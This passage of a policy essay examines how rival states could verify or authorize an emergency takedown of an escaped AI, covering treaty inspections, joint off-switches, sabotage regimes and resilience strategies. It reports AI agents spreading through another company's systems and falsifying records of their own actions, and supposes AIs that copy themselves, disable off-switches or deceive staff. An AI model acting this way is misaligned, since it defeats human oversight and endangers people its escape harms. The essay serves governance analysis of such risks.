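Those limits assume that the harm stays constant, which is optimistic for an AI that copies itself. If the hourly harm starts at 1 and doubles every three hours, the limits shrink to about eight hours and a little over three hours. That could be less time than it takes to find an interpreter and reach a minister at night.

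## Inspection, joint authorization and shared off-switches

Even with a hotline or a declared red line, the target state has to rely on the acting state's word. Rivals could share the evidence or make the decision jointly. Suppose inspectors from both countries had been working in the hypothetical data center for a year before the pumps stopped. If an AI had escaped, each government would have heard about it from its own people, and both could check the records behind a claim of emergency.

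### Inspectors in the data center

Four researchers at MIRI wrote the most detailed plan for this kind of inspection, a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). No government has adopted it, and the researchers accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs of more than 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the banned level, so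 a single small cluster would be of little use for breaking the rules.

Inspectors would work continuously in the declared facilities, alongside tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. A technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. If it couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off. The host would know who was in the building and what they were measuring.

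With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so operators could make training impractical by installing slow cables. Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous than to rule out training. Since an emergency takedown usually concerns a finished model, inspections would be better at exposing a secret bid for superintelligence than at recognizing a loss of control. Unlike satellites, though, inspectors in the building might notice engineers trying and failing to shut a system down.

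A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the team. But the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, so as drafted, either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. Even a prompt inspection could arrive too late in an emergency, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours in July 2026.

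Hidden sites are the obvious way to cheat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", a critical challenge for AI treaties. It examines whether a state could put them on the seabed, though it's unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model.

Training sites will become easier to hide if training keeps needing less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A site with 3,700 chips would use well under the 10 megawatts or so at which an automated search of satellite images can reliably detect a site. Partly for this reason, the draft would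 also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

### AI inspectors

A human inspector who understands a laboratory's code well enough to judge it will also learn the laboratory's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector instead, which would read the code and commands on site, then issue a short report or a simple verdict on compliance. The foreign government might learn only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and expect it to be most useful in the far future, when AI development may need fewer chips or less centralization.

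The two governments would have to agree on who builds the AI inspector. If the host built it, it could train the inspector to approve everything. If the rival built it, the host would worry that the inspector was smuggling secrets out in the wording of its reports. They could build it together, but neither could be sure what the finished model would do. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), methods for working out what happens inside a neural network can't yet provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Nuclear inspection is easier because inspectors can rely on physical measurements.

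The host could also show the inspector harmless code and run something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is about fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. Such fingerprints might help an inspector check that the chips did the work the inspector was shown.

A one-word verdict would also be weak evidence in a dispute. If the inspector reported a violation, the host could call it a mistake, and nobody could settle the argument without seeing the secrets the inspector was supposed to protect. A verdict on whether a facility is building a destabilizing model also would not show whether its operators have lost control of one. In an emergency, the inspector would need to determine, for example, whether any system had kept running in the past day after its operators ordered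 it to stop. The answer would depend on the operators' logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

### What inspectors can use in 2026

Ordinary inspection visits are the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, although it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level, which the scale's designers consider not yet feasible, includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips, and constant monitoring for active deception.

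*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two remote methods meant to show where exported chips are as relatively established: video inspection and live video tours in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. Both can detect a violation but can't stop one. Using them for export controls would be good preparation for a treaty.

Mechanisms built into the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that it would take two to five years to develop ones that could withstand a capable state's secret attempts to break them. Today's chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring, so Scher and colleagues think inspectors would have to be physically present unless the chips were off. Governments could therefore set up a basic inspection regime in 2026, but its inspectors would have to see much that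 the host would prefer to keep secret.

### Attacks that a treaty allows

The draft agreement also covers attacks on violators, an idea Yudkowsky raised in 2023. These "protective actions" include hacking a project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

Any member state may take such action without a prior vote, but it needs "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. The draft doesn't specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, so in practice the acting state would. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so proof of an oversized training run would be enough, even if the operators had perfect control of it.

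The draft sets several limits on these attacks:

- Except in emergencies, the acting state has to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker can't use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
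- The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the violation has stopped, the chips have been given up or destroyed, or the acting state decides that the threat is over.

In return, members promise not to retaliate against attacks that meet these requirements. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and may call for sanctions if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

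This arrangement is weakest between the two countries most likely to need it. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, the Council would consist of the attacker and the target. Its decisions require consensus, so each could presumably block a finding in the other's favor. Adding members wouldn't help as long as each had a veto. The review would work better for an attack on a third country, although that country would have no vote on it.

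The draft's rules also fit prevention better than an emergency takedown. An AI that breaks into hospitals may be nowhere near superintelligent, and its developers may have trained it legally. The draft might not cover a neighboring state's attack on the data center running that AI, in which case the state would have to rely on ordinary self-defense. But it could still follow the draft's rule on public statements. If it announced at the start that it would restore the pumps once the operators could contain the AI, the target state could hold it to that promise.

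The draft has a separate process for disputes. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to give an explanation. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait before attacking, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

### How a treaty attack looks from outside

A state that never agreed to the treaty's rules would still be restricted by them, because members would generally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and could still face attack afterwards. To a country outside the treaty, the coalition might look like two AI powers dividing the technology between themselves.

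Still, the treaty would remove one reason for suspicion. If the United States and China had both stopped training frontier models, destroying a third country's project would give neither a lead over the other. Approval of the attack by both countries would also reduce suspicion, since each would have reason to object to an operation that served only the other. The draft allows the Council to recommend an attack with both countries' approval but doesn't require members to wait for a recommendation.

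That approval would reassure an outsider less if it thought the two powers shared an interest in keeping it weak. Suppose the outsider starts with the worked example's 1:4 odds of emergency to sabotage. If the Council would approve 60% of genuine emergency takedowns and 5% of sabotage attempts, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 12 and lowers the probability of sabotage from 80% to 25%. If the outsider thinks the Council would approve 40% of sabotage attempts against countries like itself, the ratio falls to 1.5 and approval lowers the probability only to 73%.

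An attack approved by a treaty body would therefore look less hostile only if some of those who approved it had a reason to refuse. Approval from one of the target state's allies would be more convincing than a unanimous vote by its rivals. Under the draft, the Council could invite other countries to its debates, but they would have no vote.

### A switch that several states hold

With a joint off-switch, the target state would have agreed in advance to a way to shut down its own chips. If the neighboring state used the switch, nobody would have to rewrite the software that runs the pumps, and a shared log could show which governments had ordered the shutdown. The technicians would then have no intruder to look for, but they might still wonder why the governments had ordered it.

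Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches as "multilateral maiming", the cooperative counterpart of sabotage, without explaining how one would work. Scher and colleagues mention several possible designs:

- The chips in declared facilities could include a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable them remotely when it can't verify compliance.
- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips.
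- Chips could have hardware locks that need continued approval from several countries to keep running.

They leave the last two out of the draft itself and suggest them for parties that worry about withdrawals.

A kill switch leaves the chips running unless someone uses it, while hardware locks eventually stop them unless approval is renewed. If renewing approval or using the kill switch requires every country's consent, a single country's refusal shuts the chips down in the first case and keeps them running in the second.

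The number of holders that must agree to a shutdown affects both the chance of stopping a real emergency and the chance of a wrongful one. Suppose each holder independently votes to shut down in 80% of real emergencies and 20% of false alarms.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of a shutdown in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two holders | 96% | 36% |
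| Both of two holders | 64% | 4% |
| Any three of five holders | 94% | 6% |

Three of five looks best only if the holders decide independently. If three of them were allies that always voted together, they would decide every case, and the figures would become 80% and 20%. A country would probably refuse to join a shared off-switch if its rival's alliance held a majority of the votes.

If only two countries share an off-switch, there may be no good rule for who can authorize its use. If either can use it alone, each has given its rival a tool for sabotage. If both must agree, the target state can veto a takedown on its own territory, perhaps because it doesn't want to admit that its engineers have failed.

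A shared off-switch could let any holder order a short pause and require a majority to extend it. If a pause lasted six hours, a country that abused the power every week would delay its rival by 312 hours, or 13 days, a year. That is a small delay for a training run, and the log would make the pattern obvious. Six hours might still be long enough for the other governments to examine the evidence. Stopping a military system for six hours at the start of a war would do much more harm, so governments would want to exempt their military clusters, and the switch could not stop an AI that escaped into one.

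Holders could also make the switch symmetrical, so that using it stops comparable clusters in every member country, including the one that used it. A country trying to catch up would then gain little, because its own project would lose as much time as its rival's. A country that depended less on AI could still use the switch to pressure one that depended on it more. A country might also hesitate to use the switch to save a neighbor's hospitals if doing so meant shutting down its own services.

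The design also affects how quickly a shutdown takes effect. If approvals for hardware locks lasted 24 hours and an AI escaped at a random moment, a refusal to renew them would take effect 12 hours later on average, almost as long as OpenAI's agents took to move through Hugging Face. Hourly approvals would cut the average to 30 minutes, but a one-hour failure in communications could stop every data center in the scheme. Voting also takes time because each government has to read the evidence and find someone with the authority to decide. Governments could shorten this by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would be enough.

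A joint off-switch wouldn't work on existing chips, which don't have one, and an escaped AI might copy itself to machines outside the scheme. The switch would also be an attractive target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that human hackers could break into it, or that a misaligned AI could use it to shut off other AI systems. An AI that understood the switch might disable it before trying to escape.

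### Investigating a takedown afterwards

Independent investigators could examine a takedown whether or not it was authorized under a treaty or through a shared off-switch. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI with the company's cooperation. But after a foreign attack, investigators would need secrets from two governments that might be close to war.

The draft agreement assigns the review to the Executive Council, which can ask the coalition's technical body to compile documents and hold closed sessions. The agreement doesn't require the acting state to open its intelligence files. For a more independent review, both sides could approve the inspectors, as they do for challenge inspections, and governments could agree on the names before any crisis.

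Investigators would need at least the following:

- the victims' network records, which would show what the AI did outside the data center and when it stopped;
- copies of the affected machines from before any repairs, along with the model's files and the operators' logs and messages;
- the acting state's evidence as it stood when officials made the decision, with its list of intended targets and the code it used;
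- private interviews with the engineers who tried to stop the AI and the people who carried out the takedown.

Both governments would have reasons to refuse an inspection, since the target state's machines would contain its most valuable AI and the acting state's files would reveal how it spied. Investigators could read each government's material in that government's secure rooms and publish only their conclusions. They would also need logs stored outside the data center, because the AI might have altered the ones inside or the attack might have destroyed them.

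With that access, they could probably establish whether the AI had acted against its operators' intentions, whether the operators could still have stopped it, and whether the damage went beyond what was needed to stop it. Motive would be harder to establish, because a careful opportunist might pass every test unless the files on the decision contained something incriminating.

The target state may decide within days whether to retaliate, while a full investigation could take months. The investigators could quickly publish a finding on one narrow question, such as whether the hospital break-ins ended when the pumps stopped. The finding would not settle whether the takedown was necessary, but it would be hard to dismiss, particularly if hospitals in several countries supplied the records.

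A review can also discourage false claims, but only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. If investigators have a 60% chance of exposing a saboteur, the penalty has to be at least 1.67 times what the saboteur gained. Sanctions might meet that standard for an ordinary commercial project, but a government that thought it was preventing a rival's permanent dominance would probably accept them.

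### Threats of sabotage or a coordinated halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Scher wrote with Peter Barnett of MIRI, compares a regime in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage with one in which they agree to stop. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning all the technical, legal and institutional systems needed to halt dangerous AI worldwide, which is much broader than a joint off-switch in a set of chips. They want governments to eventually use it for a halt that might last decades. They rate the risks of each regime as follows.

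| Risk | Threat of sabotage | Off Switch and halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Medium | Low |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | Low | Low |
| War | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they already favored a halt. The low rating for war applies to a halt that governments have agreed on. A halt that some countries reject would need enforcement, which could include bombing under the later MIRI draft. Barnett and Scher say that the halt would be difficult to implement, whereas the sabotage regime needs little cooperation and might come about by default.

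Barnett and Scher argue that the stability of a sabotage regime also depends on a rival's *breakout time*, the time it needs to complete a forbidden project. If spies would notice a project within three months and sabotage would take two more, a breakout time of 12 months is safe, but four months is too short. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI could automate AI research, even a state with few chips might break out quickly. States might then have to delete their most capable models, which Barnett and Scher expect would be difficult to verify. They also worry that sabotage could stop working as each side fixes the weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed.

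A halt would make an emergency takedown easier to believe. In a sabotage regime with four acts of sabotage a year and one emergency takedown every ten years, the starting odds of emergency to sabotage were 1:40. If a halt reduced sabotage to one act every five years and emergencies to one every twenty, the odds would be 1:4. The evidence in the worked example would then put the probability of sabotage at 14%, compared with 62.5% under the sabotage regime. These numbers are invented, but a halt should improve the odds as long as it reduces sabotage by a larger proportion than emergencies.

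Barnett and Scher think a regime of mutual sabotage could come to resemble their Off Switch as states added inspections and gave up infrastructure to make it more stable. This would be a gradual route to a halt, but the attacks along the way might destroy the trust that inspections need. And if states stopped at a stable balance of threats, AI companies could still rush ahead for commercial reasons and lose control of what they built.

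The Off Switch combines the ability to respond to urgent dangers, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, with the ability to maintain a worldwide moratorium. Governments could develop the two separately. Barnett and Scher consider the emergency response insufficient on its own but note that it has much broader support. A government that would never accept a moratorium could still help plan how to shut down an escaped AI, because the AI might attack that country's hospitals no matter who built it.

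## Resilience and mutual restraint in place of sabotage

Inspections and joint off-switches need at least two governments to agree, but a government can start building resilience on its own, by arranging its AI industry so that an attack does little lasting damage. If the hypothetical data center had a duplicate in another province where engineers could resume the training the next morning, their government would lose much less by waiting to find out why the pumps had stopped. Two proposals from RAND rely on resilience and drop the threat of sabotage.

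### Mazarr's case for restraint

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, sets out his alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He thinks cause and effect in biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for great intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps most, people will still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the products, which can take years. If he is right, neither country will suddenly become able to dominate the other, so neither will have a reason to attack to prevent that.

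He expects a growing number of smaller dangers instead, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing unintended harm. Few of these would come from a rival great power, and bombing its data centers wouldn't prevent them.

Mazarr's strategy has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate other countries.
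- Intelligence agencies would follow AI programs in China and elsewhere. They would also look for signs of misuse and loss of control, and improve their ability to trace attacks.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- AI companies and the government would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate data centers. The rest of society would prepare to recover from disasters and to keep working when its systems are damaged.

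Mazarr calls the whole strategy Resilient Equilibrium and considers the last element the most important. His model is the secure second strike of the Cold War. He thinks MAIM gets that history backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to win by attacking first, whereas MAIM would make attacking first a policy. He wants a country to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack prompted by superintelligence.

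The promises are the weakest part, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for them to solve the problem alone. The U.S. and Chinese leaders did make one related promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes that agreement as modest but a possible foundation for restraint in AI.

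A promise not to attack AI progress would also make an emergency takedown look like a broken promise, because disabling an escaped AI sets its developer back. The agreement could avoid this by making an exception for emergency takedowns, but saboteurs would then claim that the exception covered their attacks.

Two of the elements also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing its own. If China followed the same advice, each side would know less about the other, and an outside state would find it harder to recognize a real emergency.

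### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller want their AGI Rideout strategy to help the United States avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than win the race or slow it down. They worry that governments will race recklessly because they expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026) compares the transition to shooting the rapids, where a large part of the task is to survive. Mueller said that governments have only limited influence over the technology and can't see very far ahead.

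The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. A country that could ride out a nuclear attack didn't have to respond immediately. In the 1950s, many people feared that a surprise attack would destroy their country's weapons before it could use them. By the late 1960s, the American and Soviet arsenals were much more likely to survive a first strike, so leaders had more time to think in a crisis. Frelinger said this made the system more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings. Mistaking an emergency takedown for sabotage is one such misunderstanding, and the target state needs time to clear it up.

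The strategy calls for a more resilient AI industry and for ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique on an anonymous blog, lists more specific measures, including hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity, protecting key staff, and creating a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The United States could take most of these steps alone, whereas Mazarr's promises need a response from Beijing.

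According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves about intelligence gathering. They doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they expect the new center to notice dangerous uses of AI early enough to respond. These views may be compatible, since an army usually has to test a weapon and train people to use it, which spies can notice more easily than an improvement in a model. But an AI that escapes control might give no such warning. The strategy is also probably more expensive than they suggest, according to the critique, because spare capacity and security take money and engineers away from research.

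### What resilience does to the threshold for retaliation

In the worked example, the target state retaliates when it thinks the probability of sabotage is above E / (E + L), where E is the loss from punishing a genuine emergency takedown and L is the loss from leaving sabotage unanswered. Resilience reduces L. If backups and spare chips cut L to a quarter of E, the threshold rises to

E / (E + E/4) = 80%.

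| Loss from unanswered sabotage | Retaliate above | What is enough to prevent retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| L = 9E | 10% | None of the three signals |
| L = E | 50% | Evidence that the target state can check |
| L = E/4 | 80% | A public claim of emergency |

In the earlier example, a public claim of emergency lowered the probability of sabotage only from 80% to 77%, but that is now enough to prevent retaliation. An attacker that said nothing would still face retaliation. The example assumes that 60% of rescuers and 50% of saboteurs claim an emergency, so silence raises the probability of sabotage to 83%.

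An honest state could also keep its evidence secret. If the damage is limited but the acting state supplies no proof, the probability of sabotage is 76%, which is below the new threshold, so the state would no longer have to risk a war to protect its spies. Even in a rivalry with four acts of sabotage a year, a rescuer with all the evidence in the worked example would escape retaliation, because the probability of sabotage in that case was 62.5%.

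But a saboteur that made the same claim would escape too. On these numbers, more than three-quarters of the attacks that the target state forgave after a bare claim would be sabotage. Resilience makes mistakes about the motive less harmful, but it doesn't help anyone work out the motive. And if forgiving one attack encouraged three more of the same size, L would equal E again and the threshold would return to 50%.

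Resilience should discourage those extra attacks by making them less useful. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of success without interference, and its success would leave a rival 100 units worse off. If sabotage cuts the chance to 20%, the rival gains an expected 60 units by attacking, so only a severe response would deter it. If backups keep the chance at 70%, the rival gains 10, and sanctions might be enough.

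The acting state can also prepare, which Mazarr covers under society-wide resilience. If the neighbor's hospitals could treat patients with paper records while an AI was attacking their computers, the neighbor could wait longer for the operators to reply. The earlier calculation of how long a rescuer should wait gave a limit of five hours if only one request in five got through. If paper records cut the hourly harm to a quarter, the limit becomes 20 hours, provided the harm doesn't grow. The operators might stop the AI themselves in that time, and then nobody would have to touch the pumps.

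### Hardened systems in an emergency

Many of the measures that protect an AI system from saboteurs also protect it from rescuers.

| Measure | Effect on sabotage | Effect on an emergency takedown from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups of models and data | Developers lose less work | Little, though restoring a dangerous model brings the danger back |
| Spare chips and cooling parts | Repairs take less time | Little |
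| Strong network security | Keeps hackers out | Keeps rescuers out, but may also keep the AI in |
| Automatic switching to another site | Work continues during the attack | The AI continues too |
| Hidden or scattered sites | Attackers miss some of them | Rescuers miss some of them |
| Air defenses | Stop drones and missiles | Stop a last-resort strike |

Backups and spare parts help developers recover after an attack, which reduces L while leaving the system about as easy to stop. They might even make the target state more willing to accept a rescuer, since it would expect to get its work back. The other measures keep the system running during an attack, which is dangerous if its operators want to stop it and can't.

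Scattering an AI across sites makes it much harder to disable. If it runs at five sites and rescuers have an independent 80% chance of disabling it at each one, they have only a 33% chance of disabling it at all five. Automatic switching could be worse, because software designed to deal with power cuts might move the AI to another building within minutes of the neighbor stopping the pumps. The neighbor would see the hospital break-ins continue, might conclude that the operators had restarted the AI on purpose, and might then use something more destructive.

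Hardening can also frighten a rival before any emergency. The originators of MAIM oppose it partly because they think it signals a bid for dominance. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see the Rideout measures as preparation for confrontation or a technological monopoly. The United States would have the same difficulty judging the purpose of Chinese data centers inside mountains.

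*AI 2040*, by AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, recommends the reverse. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, AI companies publish all their research, and governments deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The world delays superintelligence until 2040, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If AI hardware stayed easy to destroy, a rescuer could stop an escaped AI more easily, and the published research would help outsiders judge the danger. But saboteurs could attack the hardware just as easily, so L would stay high and the target state would be less patient with an unsupported claim of emergency. The plan relies on openness to make sabotage rare.

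### Stopping one's own systems

A state could in principle resist sabotage and still stop its own AI quickly, because its engineers, unlike foreign hackers, have physical access to the site. For instance, each site could have a circuit breaker that two staff members must pull by hand. Neither hackers nor the AI could reach it over the network, although the AI might try to deceive the staff.

Scattered sites make an AI harder to shut down, for operators as well as rescuers. If an AI runs at 20 sites and each has a 98% chance of shutting down within an hour of the order, there is only a 67% chance that all of them do. If regular drills raised each site's chance to 99.9%, the chance of a complete shutdown would be 98%.

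The operators also need to know where every copy is running, as OpenAI's slow shutdown in July 2026 showed. A register of which models run on which machines would have helped. In its study of mutual restraint, RAND recommends that governments treat computing registries, licensing, facility audits and incident reports as security measures as well as regulation. The register would need strong protection, because a saboteur could use it as a list of targets.

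Rivals could watch the drills. Each country could let the other choose, without notice, when a data center had to stop. A meter on the power line would show how long the shutdown took without revealing what the chips had been computing. Stopping for one hour a month would take three hours from a 90-day training run, or about 0.14% of its time, plus whatever time the engineers needed to restart it. RAND also suggests investing in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even while a chip is processing it, so that a state can prove more about its AI without giving away its secrets.

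A successful drill shows that the operators can stop an AI that isn't resisting, but not that they could stop one that had copied itself elsewhere or tampered with the controls. Still, it would give a neighboring country a good reason to ask the operators for a shutdown before attacking. If a data center had stopped within ten minutes in every drill and then failed to stop during a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, the neighbor would have evidence that either the operators had lost control or their government didn't want the attacks to end. The neighbor could collect that evidence before a takedown, and other countries could check it.

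Each government would have to decide whether the reassurance was worth the exposure. In RAND's model, mutual restraint depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome, and both may stay secretive if either doubts that the other will open up. RAND suggests easing that burden through technical help or shared monitoring. China might hesitate to let American engineers install meters in its data centers, so a neutral country might have to make them.

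### If a short lead is decisive

Both RAND strategies assume that a country can tolerate falling behind for a while. Economists and strategists disagree about this. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts the view that rivals will imitate the leader and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, with the view that AGI will let the leader entrench itself permanently.

The disagreement is more about the value of the lead than its size. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, puts China two to three months behind the United States in frontier models and says that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage. AI Futures also expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead. But its forecasters think a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months,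 and that some of its options would amount to taking over the world.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, supports the more patient view. He compares developing AGI to a sprint, followed by a marathon to put it to use. He expects AI accidents to become common, because AI is entering systems so complex and tightly connected that some failures are inevitable. A country that handles accidents well could overtake one that got AGI first.

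Suppose the leader gains 10 a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a rival starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. The rival's total catches up with the leader's eight years after the leader began. But the rival can't count on catching up if the leader can use its two-year head start to keep the rival from starting.

If a short lead is decisive, the target state also has more reason to retaliate. Suppose backups keep the ordinary damage from sabotage at E/4, but there is a 1% chance that the remaining delay makes the target state lose the race, which would be 100 times as bad as E. That chance adds E to L. The threshold falls from 80% to 44%, and the target state again retaliates unless it receives evidence that it can check.

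The Cold War model also fails here. A missile that survives an attack stays in its silo until somebody orders its launch, whereas an AI project that survives can go on to produce superintelligence. A resilient project therefore reassures its owner more than its rival. A government that expected the leader's data centers to be out of its hackers' reach in two years might attack this year or prepare missiles. *Analytical Evaluation Report* calls self-improving AI the biggest gap in the Rideout strategy, because riding out the transition might only postpone a country's irrelevance.

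Mazarr addresses part of this. His third element keeps the United States close to the front so that it doesn't become desperate, and he acknowledges that leaders who believed in a sudden, decisive advantage might behave as MAIM predicts. He sees little sign of that belief in either country, and most reports he has seen describe Chinese experts as viewing the competition as gradual. But beliefs can change more quickly than data centers can. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored aggressive responses that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, giving up the time that resilience is supposed to provide.

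Chessen (2026), another RAND researcher, would rather not choose yet, since nobody knows which view is right. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, he describes seven typical strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and says that each relies on unresolved assumptions. He wants the United States to avoid committing too early or too late. His plan includes technology for verifying possible agreements, better knowledge of who has computing power, and "break-glass" plans for crises, according to a summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

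Some forms of resilience keep more options open than others. Offline backups, spare parts, shutdown drills and a register of running models would be useful whether or not a lead in AI is decisive, and they wouldn't hinder a rescuer. Hidden sites and automatic switching are a gamble on gradual progress and well-behaved AI. If a lead is decisive, they give a frightened rival a reason to attack early, and if an AI escapes, they make it harder to stop.
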